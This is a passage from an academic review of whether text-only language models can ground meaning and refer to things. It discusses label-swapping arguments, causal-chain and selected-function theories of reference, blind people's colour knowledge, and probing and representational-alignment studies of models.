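Grounding alone wouldn't remove the difficulty. A person who ran the program for every n up to 100 and saw the output would be just as unable to tell 101 from infinity without seeing M. The theorem therefore concerns the limits of inferring a rule from finitely many examples, which apply to learners that can perceive and act in the world too. The judge's inability to ask questions also matters, since one question about n = 150 would let it get that case right. A language model that answers from its weights alone is in the judge's position, but one that can run the program is not.

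Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect English to be harder than code, since a word like "that" can depend on surroundings the text never mentions. They also describe a corpus that pools many people's writing and reveals only whether *someone* treats two sentences as equally true. Suppose one author thinks "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is new" are both false. A second author may agree, or may think the bridge is new but unsafe. The corpus gives the same answer in both cases, so no number of questions would tell a learner whether anybody believes the bridge is new. Real documents are more informative because they contain clues about who wrote them.

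### Swapping the labels

Even where learning succeeds, the learner finds out only which expressions have the same value. It knows that "2+2" equals "4", but not that "4" is the number of legs on a dog. Critics of text-only learning can extend this point to language as a whole by arguing that a model might know every relation among words and still be unable to choose between several assignments of words to things that fit those relations equally well.

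Suppose a learner's entire corpus is "Lemons are yellow", "Limes are green" and "Lemons are bigger than limes". These sentences are true as we understand them, but they are also true if "lemon" means lime, "lime" means lemon, "yellow" means green, "green" means yellow and "bigger" means smaller. Nothing in the corpus favours one reading over the other. Hilary Putnam used mathematical logic in 1980 to argue that many interpretations are always possible. *Einleitung* (2025), a German introduction to his papers, explains that adding a theory of what the words refer to doesn't help, because that theory has several interpretations too.

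The usual reply is that a rich body of text allows few such swaps of meaning. If "bigger" meant smaller, then for "Elephants are bigger than mice" to be true, "elephant" would have to mean mouse and "mouse" would have to mean elephant. If "green" meant yellow, then for "Grass is green" to be true, "grass" would have to mean something yellow, and "Cows eat grass" would have to be true of it as well. Each new sentence requires further changes, and soon no ordinary things fit.

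Similarities between words narrow the possibilities in the same way. If four colours are spaced evenly around a circle, so that each is equally similar to its two neighbours, there are 24 ways of assigning four names to them. Eight of these preserve every similarity, because turning the circle or flipping it over does not change any distances. If every pair is a different distance apart, only one assignment fits. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review work suggesting that each real concept has its own pattern of similarities to the others, and that matching two sets of concepts by these patterns gets easier as the sets grow. Larger sets have more possible assignments, and ten concepts already allow 3.6 million, but the number of similarities that an assignment has to fit also grows, from 45 for ten concepts to 4,950 for a hundred.

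The reply works against swaps that use ordinary properties. Putnam's argument also allows strange ones, in which "bigger" might mean smaller for fruit and bigger for animals, and no amount of text excludes these. Guerzhoy answers with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that explains the data. But what counts as simple depends on the concepts the learner starts with. Ramidi and Scharp, arguing about a different matter, cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which in their version applies to things that are green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" sounds complicated to us, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally complicated definition for "green". A learner from text therefore needs preferences somewhat like ours. This difficulty isn't peculiar to language models, because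 a child has also seen only a limited number of green things and needs such preferences too.

A unique match also requires something to match the words with. Ramidi and Scharp give the octopus a camera, so that it could look for the mapping that best fits the pattern of similarities among its pictures to the pattern among the islanders' words. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with no links between the two. They thought it ridiculous to expect such a model to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. If matching by structure works, the data already contain the connection, and measurements of how well text and image models align suggest that such matching partly works. An octopus without a camera still has nothing to compare its words with. Whether its words could refer to things anyway is a separate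 dispute, in which *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues against inferring that a model's words don't refer because its input is only symbols.

Michael asks how much the octopus would still have to learn if it came ashore. Suppose that from the messages alone it has worked out where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of these words mean. On land, A shows it a light colour and a dark one, a warm one and a cool one, a vivid one and a washed-out one. It can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted in the online discussion that a small "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner a long way. That is compatible with her view that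 text alone is not enough, but it leaves open how little has to come from outside the text.

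## Whether the words of a text-trained model refer to things

An octopus that never comes ashore can't pick out anything lavender, but its word "lavender" may still refer to something. People can ask about uranium even if they can't tell it from lead. Philosophers disagree about what connects their word to the metal, and about whether a model trained only on text could have the same connection.

### Words passed from speaker to speaker

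Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that this gets ordinary cases wrong. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If the description settled the reference, these people would be talking about Dedekind when they said "Peano". Kripke held that they are talking about Peano and are mistaken about him. On his account, someone names a thing, other people pick up the name, and each later speaker refers to the thing through this chain. Putnam made a similar point about common nouns with his example of elms and beeches.

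The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen applied this tradition to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a word refers to depends on the history of its use in a community, not on what each user knows or has perceived.
2. The text in a training corpus belongs to that history, because people wrote it using words with their usual reference.
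3. A model's use of a word comes from that text in a way that continues the history.

If all three are true, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast models with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell a word. A model produces "lemon" after "The cook squeezed a" because millions of people have used the word, whereas nobody's use of it explains the ants' tracks. They also distinguish models from photocopiers, because a copied letter means what its author meant, but most of a model's sentences have no earlier author.

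The third premise is the weak one. Kripke required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything. A parrot that says "lemon" learned the word from people who used it to refer to lemons, but few would say that the parrot refers to them. Only a speaker of the language can continue the chain, so the argument needs a reason to count the model as a speaker.

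A defender can reply that the intention Kripke had in mind is modest. People who learn the word "lemon" don't resolve to keep its reference. They use the word as others do and accept correction. A model uses the word in new sentences as people do, and it usually changes its answer when a user corrects it. The parrot does none of this. But this reply relies on what the model can do with the word, so the word's history is not enough by itself. Critics can also deny that such behaviour amounts to an intention.

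Suppose a software agent sorting a restaurant's records creates a file, calls it "lemon_prices_2", and uses the name in messages to other agents. If the name refers to the file, a model started the chain of reference instead of inheriting it from a person. Someone who denies that the name refers has to explain what it lacks, since the other agents use it to find the right file.

### Meaning as a place among concepts

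Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning without any direct connection to things. They drew on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Someone with the concept of a lemon infers that a lemon is a fruit, expects it to be sour, and rules out that it is a mineral. If such relations make up the concept's meaning, a model's internal states would have that meaning if they stood in the same relations.

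The theory works well for some words. Anyone who can infer "lemons are sour" from "lemons are sour and limes are green", and can infer the whole sentence from its two halves, has mastered "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's representation of such a word might be as meaningful as any representation of it can be. They also cite evidence that models can learn which sentences entail which others from patterns of co-occurrence. "Postage stamp" is a less abstract example. A stamp is whatever shows that someone has paid to send a letter, whether a printed square or a code written on the envelope, so its role matters more than its appearance.

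The role of a word like "water" in inference doesn't fully determine what it refers to. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone could analyse the liquids, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences using "water" but referred to different substances. The relabelling objection also relies on the fact that relations among words can stay the same while the things they refer to change. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* adds that the relations among human concepts depend on perception, action and social practice. On that view, showing that a model has a similar network of relations doesn't show that its network has the same kind of meaning.

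Defenders have two replies. They can treat role and reference as separate parts of meaning, with the word's history supplying the reference. Role then explains how "water" works in reasoning, and the chain of speakers explains why it refers to one liquid and not the other. Alternatively, they can include perception and action in the role, so that part of the role of "sour" is how people react to a sour taste. A text-only model would then have the whole role of "and" and nearly all of the role of "prime number", but would be missing much of the role of "sour". On either reply, relations among words don't establish reference on their own, so if a text-only model's words refer to lemons, something else must explain why.

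### States that training selected

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with a model's internal states instead of its words. They ask what it takes for a state of any system to be about something, and take their answer from theories of how animals' brains represent the world.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But tree rings also carry information about a tree's age, and nobody thinks the rings refer to anything. A representation must also be able to be wrong, which smoke can't be. To explain error, these theories use the biological idea of a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it is how past hearts helped animals survive. A heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function. In the same way, a frog has cells that fire when a fly crosses its field of view and trigger a strike of the tongue. Frogs whose cells fired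 at flies got fed and left descendants, so the cells' function is to detect flies, and they are in error when they fire at a pellet.

This gives two conditions for a state to refer to something:

- **Information.** The state correlates with the thing because a chain of causes connects them, and the system uses the state for the information it carries.
- **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.

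Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the information condition. Text reflects its writers' experience, and even word order often mirrors the world, as when the verbs in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of events. The causal chain from the world to the model passes through other people, but most people are also connected to enriched uranium only through others. In their 2026 blog post, they concede that a text-only model, unlike any animal, depends entirely on such chains.

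The selection condition is harder to meet because the loss measures only whether the model predicted the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens is a model's proximate function, and that by doing so it may also serve ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately.

Their clearest case is post-training on human judgements of truth. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and mark the one with fewer falsehoods, and training makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. If judges prefer an answer in which lemons grow on trees to one in which they grow on vines, training strengthens whatever internal states helped to produce the preferred answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states persist because they carry information about lemons, and that their success depends on how lemons grow. A model can meet the condition and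 still make false statements, just as a frog's cells are about flies even though they sometimes fire at pellets. Since the states help to cause the model's output, the words in the output refer too.

Grindrod, a philosopher, objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure, that pretrained models are already impressive without it, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has meaning. They argue that many simple animals have states that are about things, and that a complicated system could produce remarkable output without any such states.

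Their argument about pretraining alone is more tentative. It starts from the fact that people can describe one situation in many ways. Suppose a corpus describes 100 situations, each in the same 1,000 phrasings. Memorising the sentences would take 100,000 entries, but storing the situations and phrasings separately would take only 1,100. Training therefore favours a network that keeps track of the situation the words describe.

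Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers found that the network's internal numbers recorded, for each square, whether it was empty or which player's disc was on it. When they changed these numbers to represent a flipped disc, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the new board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pretraining can select internal states because they track a subject, but presumably only in limited domains. They suggest that similar selection could happen within a single prompt if worked examples set a task whose correct answers depend on the world.

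The selection condition has the awkward consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their states are about anything. Suppose the random starting weights of an untrained network happened to be identical to those of a finished model, so that both gave the same answers to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained network's states would be about nothing, because no learning process selected them, although even brief further training would begin to give them functions. Some philosophers define a part's function by what it now contributes to the whole system. That definition would treat the two networks alike, but it makes it harder to explain why a part counts as faulty.

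### Dogs, or text about dogs

Othello is an unusually favourable case. The list of moves determines the position of every disc, whether or not anyone played the game on a physical board, whereas a list of sentences about dogs doesn't determine what any dog is doing.

Suppose a state inside a pretrained model becomes active in passages about dogs and raises the probability of "barked". Training kept the state because it improved predictions. Its function might be to track dogs or to track what people write about dogs, and both descriptions fit as long as writers are right about dogs. The same question arises for the heart, since pumping and thumping normally go together. We answer it by asking which would have mattered without the other. The heart's function is to pump, because a heart that pumped silently would still have kept an animal alive, whereas thumping alone would not.

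The same test applies to training. In one imaginary case, all dogs fall silent and nobody writes about it. In another, dogs go on barking but writers everywhere falsely report that they have stopped, and readers believe them. The table shows which answer to "Do dogs bark?" training would favour in each case, depending on what determines success.

| What determines success | Dogs fall silent, nobody writes about it | Dogs still bark, writers report that they stopped |
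|---|---|---|
| The next token in newly written text | Yes (false) | No (false) |
| Judges who rely on what they have read | Yes (false) | No (false) |
| Judges who go and listen to dogs | No (true) | Yes (true) |

By this test, next-token prediction selects internal states because they track text about dogs. Information about dogs helps the model only to the extent that writers share it. A model that correctly predicts a false sentence gets the full reward, whereas a frog that strikes at a fly-like image gets no meal if there is no fly.

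A defender can point out that what a state is for may differ from what it is about. The frog's cells survived because they led to more offspring, but they represent flies. Similarly, a state might track dogs as a means of predicting text. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a model's states must be about text simply because its objective is text. But the test still applies, and it concerns what information made the state useful. In both imaginary cases, that was information about what people write.

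Philosophers have long had a similar difficulty with frogs, arguing over whether the frog's cells represent flies, food or small dark moving things, since all three usually came together. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries about exact content misguided once theories of representation are treated as scientific explanations. But whether a language model's states track text or animals has practical consequences. If they track text, the model will repeat widespread errors that it would avoid if they tracked animals, such as the belief that bulls react to the colour red.

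Post-training on human judgements also looks weaker by this test than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. The judges try to reward true answers, but training uses only their verdicts, which depend on what they believe. When judges check an answer against the thing it is about, the verdict depends on that thing. Much current post-training checks computer code this way, by running it to see whether it works. The selected-function account is therefore strongest when a model's output is about programs, games or calculations, and considerably weaker when it is about physical things such as dogs.

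### Is the connection only borrowed?

*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes the broader objection that the selected-function theory became credible through animals such as frogs and bees, whose own survival depends on representing the world accurately. A frog that misses the fly it represents goes hungry, whereas a language model only receives a score from human judges, who supply the contact with the world. Cojocariu accepts that training is a real form of selection, but argues that it selects for language people find adequate, so the model gets its connection to the world from its judges.

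Getting its standard of success from its trainers doesn't prevent a model's states from being about things. Customs officers train beagles to find fruit in luggage, and the trainer's rewards, not the animal's survival, determine what counts as success. The beagle has no stake in import rules, but its states are still plausibly about the smell of fruit, because fruit sets them off. A text-only model differs from the beagle in having no contact with the fruit.

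Cojocariu makes this difference central, arguing that causal ancestry is not causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is gone. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but nothing in the model changes when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring along a model trained on Earth. The settlers' language soon changes, because "heavy" applies to different weights and "outside" means a deadly near-vacuum. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

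The example shows that the model doesn't track Mars, but not that the model's words refer to nothing, since a map of Earth is still a map of Earth after someone has carried it to Mars. People's words also refer to things that no longer affect them, such as the dodo, so reference doesn't require continuous coupling to the thing referred to.

Cojocariu would answer that people can talk about dodos because they have had direct contact with other things. A child plays with dogs, attaches the word "dog" to these experiences, and only later learns to use it in general statements such as "Dogs are mammals". A language model begins with the general statements, and Cojocariu holds that further training on text cannot add the earlier stages. Most people learn some words, such as "quark", by starting from sentences. The disagreement is over whether all words could be learned that way.

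In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé take the similar view that models circumvent the grounding problem. They support it with a diagram of two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On one, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, a model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string. A separate arrow connects the person to the world through experience, and no such arrow leads from the model.

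On one view, a language model learns patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world. A person can go from the sentence "snow is white" to the claim that snow is white, and check it against snow. On this view, a model can only rearrange sentences, and the user turns the result into a claim. A model therefore succeeds if its output stays within what a well-informed person could conclude from the relevant texts. In one example that proponents give, an Air Canada chatbot fails because it offered a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. In another, a shopping company's support chatbot fails by giving correct programming advice, because its designated texts cover only customer service.

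The diagram makes the position clear but can't prove it, because it is drawn with the user doing the interpreting, which is the point Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. People, too, can take the diagram's route through texts, which omits the arrow of experience. Someone who has never been to France can learn from an encyclopedia that Paris is its capital, and their word "Paris" then refers to the city. Floridi and colleagues include such testimony among the ways people ground words, so they need to explain why it works for people and not for models.

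In his comment on their paper, Harnad makes the same point he makes about definitions. People can learn from the words of others because they first learned enough categories directly, by trial and error with corrective feedback. He also finds the arrow of experience too weak, because it stands for receiving input and not for acting.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to all these critics that a model's dependence on people explains *how* its states came to refer to things, whereas Harnad's original problem was *whether* they do so without someone interpreting them. Floridi and colleagues write that "inheritance is not possession", but inheriting something is an ordinary way of coming to possess it. This reply convincingly answers the claim that borrowed meaning can't be real meaning, but it doesn't rule out Harnad's requirement that a learner have some directly learned words before it can borrow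 others. Harnad also disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière partly because they are trying to explain different things. In *Vector Grounding?* he asks what it would take for words to mean something *to* the model, whereas they claim only that its states are about things.

### Why images and a body don't settle it

If reference depends on selection, adding a camera or a robot arm to a model makes no difference unless training also selects states for tracking things. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are not necessary because a text-only model can meet both conditions through post-training. To show that they are not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP and SayCan. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match pictures with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to anything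 beyond the pictures, since success in training meant only correct matching. SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a separate program carries out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its words refer to whatever they referred to before.

The argument works for SayCan but seems too harsh on CLIP. If the camera had been pointed at a cat instead of a dog, the photograph would have been different, and a state that still signalled "dog" would have led to the wrong caption. Training on photographs therefore favours states that track what was in front of the camera, and does so more directly than training on text. If pretraining on text can select for tracking the world in limited domains, matching photographs to captions presumably can do so for the visible features of animals.

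In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now robot control models trained on images, language and movement together. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world. A reader pointed out that engineers also adjust simple controllers, such as those that hold a motor at a set speed, until their internal states guide them to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has states with very simple content. But then referring to things would be a much smaller achievement than most people have in mind when they ask whether a language model's words mean anything.

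The post also raises doubts about the theory itself. The best account of content in artificial networks may differ from the one philosophers developed for animals, though it would still have to distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how a state can be wrong. When a system combines a language model with memory, search and other programs, it is unclear which part has the content. A model's states might also have contents that match no human concept, because its training differs so much from human learning. For example, a state might respond to dogs in stories and to wolves in fables but not to dogs in veterinary records. On the inherited-reference account, the word "dog" in the model's output would still refer to dogs because English speakers use it that way, but on the selected-function account, the state that produced the word would be about something for which English has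 no word.

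## What text-only models capture of colour, space and other perceived structure

Researchers can measure how a text-only model arranges words without settling what those words refer to. People see orange as closer to red than to green. If a model trained on text places the three words the same way, it has learned something accurate about how colours look. Psychologists have long asked a similar question about people born blind, who learn about colour from what others tell them.

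### What people born blind know about appearance

Blind people know more about colour than the philosopher John Locke supposed. In 1690 he described a blind man who had studied the names of colours and announced that he understood "scarlet" to be like the sound of a trumpet. As *Aligning sensations* explains, Locke wanted to show that the word had no meaning for a man who couldn't see. But according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, blind people know which colours are close to each other and that colours form a circle. They even share some odd associations with sighted people, who tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people do too, though less strongly.

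Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards into piles of animals with a similar shape, and did the same for skin texture and colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile. The Spearman correlation between the two groups' shares measures how far the groups agree about which animals are alike, regardless of what people called their piles.

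| | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The last column is an index that rises when people use few words and choose the same ones. Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, although sighted people describe it most consistently. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with the sighted most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black, since birds come in many colours. The blind group's colour piles correlated slightly with evolutionary relationships (0.21), while the sighted group's did not (0.03).

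Blind and sighted participants both separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals, but they differed within these divisions. Only the sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in their own texture group, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that only they judged bears to be larger than cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports a similar pattern for judgements of overall similarity, where blind and sighted people differed more about pairs such as crow and dove than about places such as swamp and bay. People may also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them.

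Some of what blind people know about colour goes beyond isolated facts. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) summarises research showing that they expect two bananas to have the same colour, as sighted people do, and understand why. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this to man-made objects and included a language model in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They named 60 objects in matched pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and asked how many colours each was likely to have. Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. Blind people often explained their answers by the maker's intentions, such as using colours to grab a child's attention.

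The model was a version of GPT-4 that Hauptman and colleagues describe as trained only on text. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data in detail, so this description may not be exact. Sighted participants' answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group, and blind participants' answers at 0.59. Both groups' answers correlated with GPT-4's at 0.50. The comparison within pairs shows whether people and the model agree on how much more colourful the fairy-tale book is than the manual. On this measure GPT-4 correlated at 0.60 with blind people but only at 0.23 with sighted people, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 30 pairs. With so few objects, this only hints that a text-only model's knowledge of colour is more like blind people's than sighted people's.

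### The arrangement of colour words

Kim and colleagues' way of comparing two groups of people also works on neural networks. Neuroscientists introduced this kind of comparison as representational similarity analysis (RSA). We can't match the numbers inside a language model one by one with anything in human vision. RSA avoids this problem by computing how similar each pair of items is within each system, then checking whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order.

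Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used RSA to compare colour words with perceived colours. They described the perceived colours in CIELAB, a system of three coordinates (lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow) in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. In an earlier study, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, and the average position of all the samples they called "orange" served as the position of "orange". Abdou and colleagues then ran web sentences containing each colour word through BERT and two similar models, and averaged the lists of numbers that the models computed for the word. They compared the 18 most common colour words, which make 153 pairs.

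Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ. Each comparison involves two pairs of words, such as red–orange and red–green, and the two systems agree if they rank the pairs the same way. τ is the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree, so a τ of 0.25 means about five in eight agree.

| Source of the word representations | RSA (τ), best layer | RSA (τ), average over layers | Linear map |
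|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| ELECTRA, a similar model | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| fastText, a program similar to word2vec | 0.23 | (one layer only) | 0.72 |
| Counts of words within three places | 0.17 | (one layer only) | 0.71 |

The RSA correlations disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the agreement in the table is not due to chance. It is modest, though, and 18 words is a small sample. Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT captures the arrangement of colours markedly better than simple counting does. The table supports that conclusion, but it shows little advantage for BERT over fastText, which came close to BERT's best layer and beat its average layer. Much of the structure was therefore available from the words that occur near a colour word.

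The last column comes from a linear map, which predicts each colour coordinate as a weighted sum of the model's numbers. Abdou and colleagues fitted the weights on some colour samples and tested them on others. The figure is the share of the variation that the map explains, minus the share it explains after they reassigned the coordinates at random. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because they represented each sample by a weighted average of the words people used for it. A sample that half the people called "orange" and half "red" lay midway between the two words. Even if every word had an arbitrary list of numbers, a map could learn from some samples which colour goes with each word, and then predict the rest. This is probably why the table of counts did almost as well as BERT. RSA doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the similarities between words.

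The models matched human perception better for warm colours than for cool ones. They also matched it less well for colour words that tend to occur in fixed phrases, such as "black" in "black market". A model can learn from such phrases how people use a word, but little about the colour.

### Directions in a grid

A model could correctly represent how words relate to each other and still be unable to connect them to anything else. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples would be enough to make the connection. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 text grids of zeros containing a single 1, each paired with a word for the position of the 1, such as "left". The models then had to label a grid with a word that had not appeared in the examples, such as "right". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest learned the words it had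 been taught and also generalised to several that it had not.

GPT-3 might have succeeded by drawing on similar grids in its training text, so Patel and Pavlick also tested it in rotated worlds, where they turned every grid by the same angle. The examples might then label a 1 at the top "left", which puts "right" at the bottom. Rotation preserves the relations among the direction words, but ordinary text doesn't use the words this way. In a third set of worlds, they scrambled the assignment of words to positions, so that learning "left" gave no clue about "right". If a model relies on how direction words relate to one another, it should generalise in the rotated worlds and fail in the scrambled ones. The largest model did better in the rotated worlds than in the scrambled ones.

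A few examples serve the same purpose here as they did for the octopus that came ashore. They also show which of several relabellings is correct, which text without them could not do. But the grid was text, so GPT-3 connected "left" to an arrangement of zeros and ones, not to the left side of anything it could see.

### Places and dates inside a network

Patel and Pavlick judged their models by what they wrote. A linear probe instead looks for information in the numbers inside a network. Gurnee and Tegmark used such probes in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and saved the list of numbers at the last token of each name in every layer. If A is the table of these numbers, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates, the probe is the table of weights W that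 minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because the smallest of these models represents each name with 4,096 numbers, so a probe with that many free weights could fit a few thousand names perfectly even if the numbers contained no geographic information. For the same reason, only predictions for names left out of the fitting count as evidence. The probes recovered approximate locations and dates for these names.

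*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed part of these data with a more flexible probe, fitted on half of 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020 and half of 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The input was only the name, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". An ordinary linear probe looks for one direction along which the year increases steadily. The new probe looks for any smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the network's numbers can predict. It found several in the middle layers of the 7-billion-weight model, so the years lie along a curve, not a straight line.

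Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, cite evidence that some properties of maps can also be recovered from counts of which words occur together, presumably because people who write about Dallas often mention Austin. The distributional hypothesis predicts that such regularities end up in a network's embeddings. Geographic facts are not perceptual knowledge in the way that colour is, since most people learn that Denver is west of Chicago from text and maps rather than by seeing it. The probing results therefore show that next-token prediction builds an organised store of facts, but they provide little evidence about whether text can replace the senses.

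A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict from a language model's internal numbers whether its answer to a problem would be correct. A probe trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model's answers were right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the information that the probes relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers. To find out whether a network uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the network's internal numbers and see how the output changes, as they did with the board positions in Othello-GPT.

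### Do models of text and of images converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whether the data are text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. In the analogy, text and images are two kinds of shadow cast by the same reality. If the hypothesis were true, learning only from text would do little to limit a model's knowledge.

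Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave the images to a model trained on images, and the captions to a language model. For each item they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model, and computed the overlap:

overlap = (number of neighbours that the two models share) / k

where k is the number of neighbours, here ten. Suppose the image model's nearest neighbours of a photograph of a lemon include limes, oranges and a tennis ball, and the language model's nearest neighbours of the caption include limes, oranges and a recipe. If three of the ten match, the overlap for the lemon is 0.3, and the score for the two models is the average over all items. Two unrelated models would score about k divided by the number of items, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had a higher overlap with the image model.

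The score also depends on what the language model is doing. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, asked text-only Qwen3 models to imagine seeing what a caption describes, or hearing it. They let each model write 128 tokens and averaged its internal numbers over that text, instead of using only those for the caption. Writing a continuation brought the models closer to an image model even without either cue. The cue to see brought the largest model closer still and moved it away from an audio model, and the cue to hear did the opposite. When the researchers averaged only over the prompt, adding a cue lowered the overlap.

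One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice and omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were filled pancakes and spaghetti, as they would be for someone looking at the pictures. Removing the sensory words from the generated text lowered the overlap, and so did adding random visual words to the captions. The improvement therefore depended on describing the right scene. The cue also helped slightly when a text-only model answered questions about pictures using captions written by another model. Asking it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1% over 2,334 questions.

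### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept Huh and colleagues' 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among many more items. It compared DINOv2, a model trained only on images, with the language model OpenLlama.

| Items searched | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | Overlap of the single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
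| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The two models shared an average of 1.35 of ten neighbours in the small collection and about one in every 125 in the large one. Two language models, or two image models, still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure doesn't always fall to near zero when the collection grows.

The overlap between the models' nearest neighbours falls as the collection grows because larger collections contain closer neighbours. Among 1,024 captioned pictures there may be only one other car, so it is the nearest neighbour in both models. Among 15 million, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable matches, but they differ. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of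 each collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, the overlap stayed stable. The two models group pictures into similar broad categories but differ in which examples within a category they place closest together.

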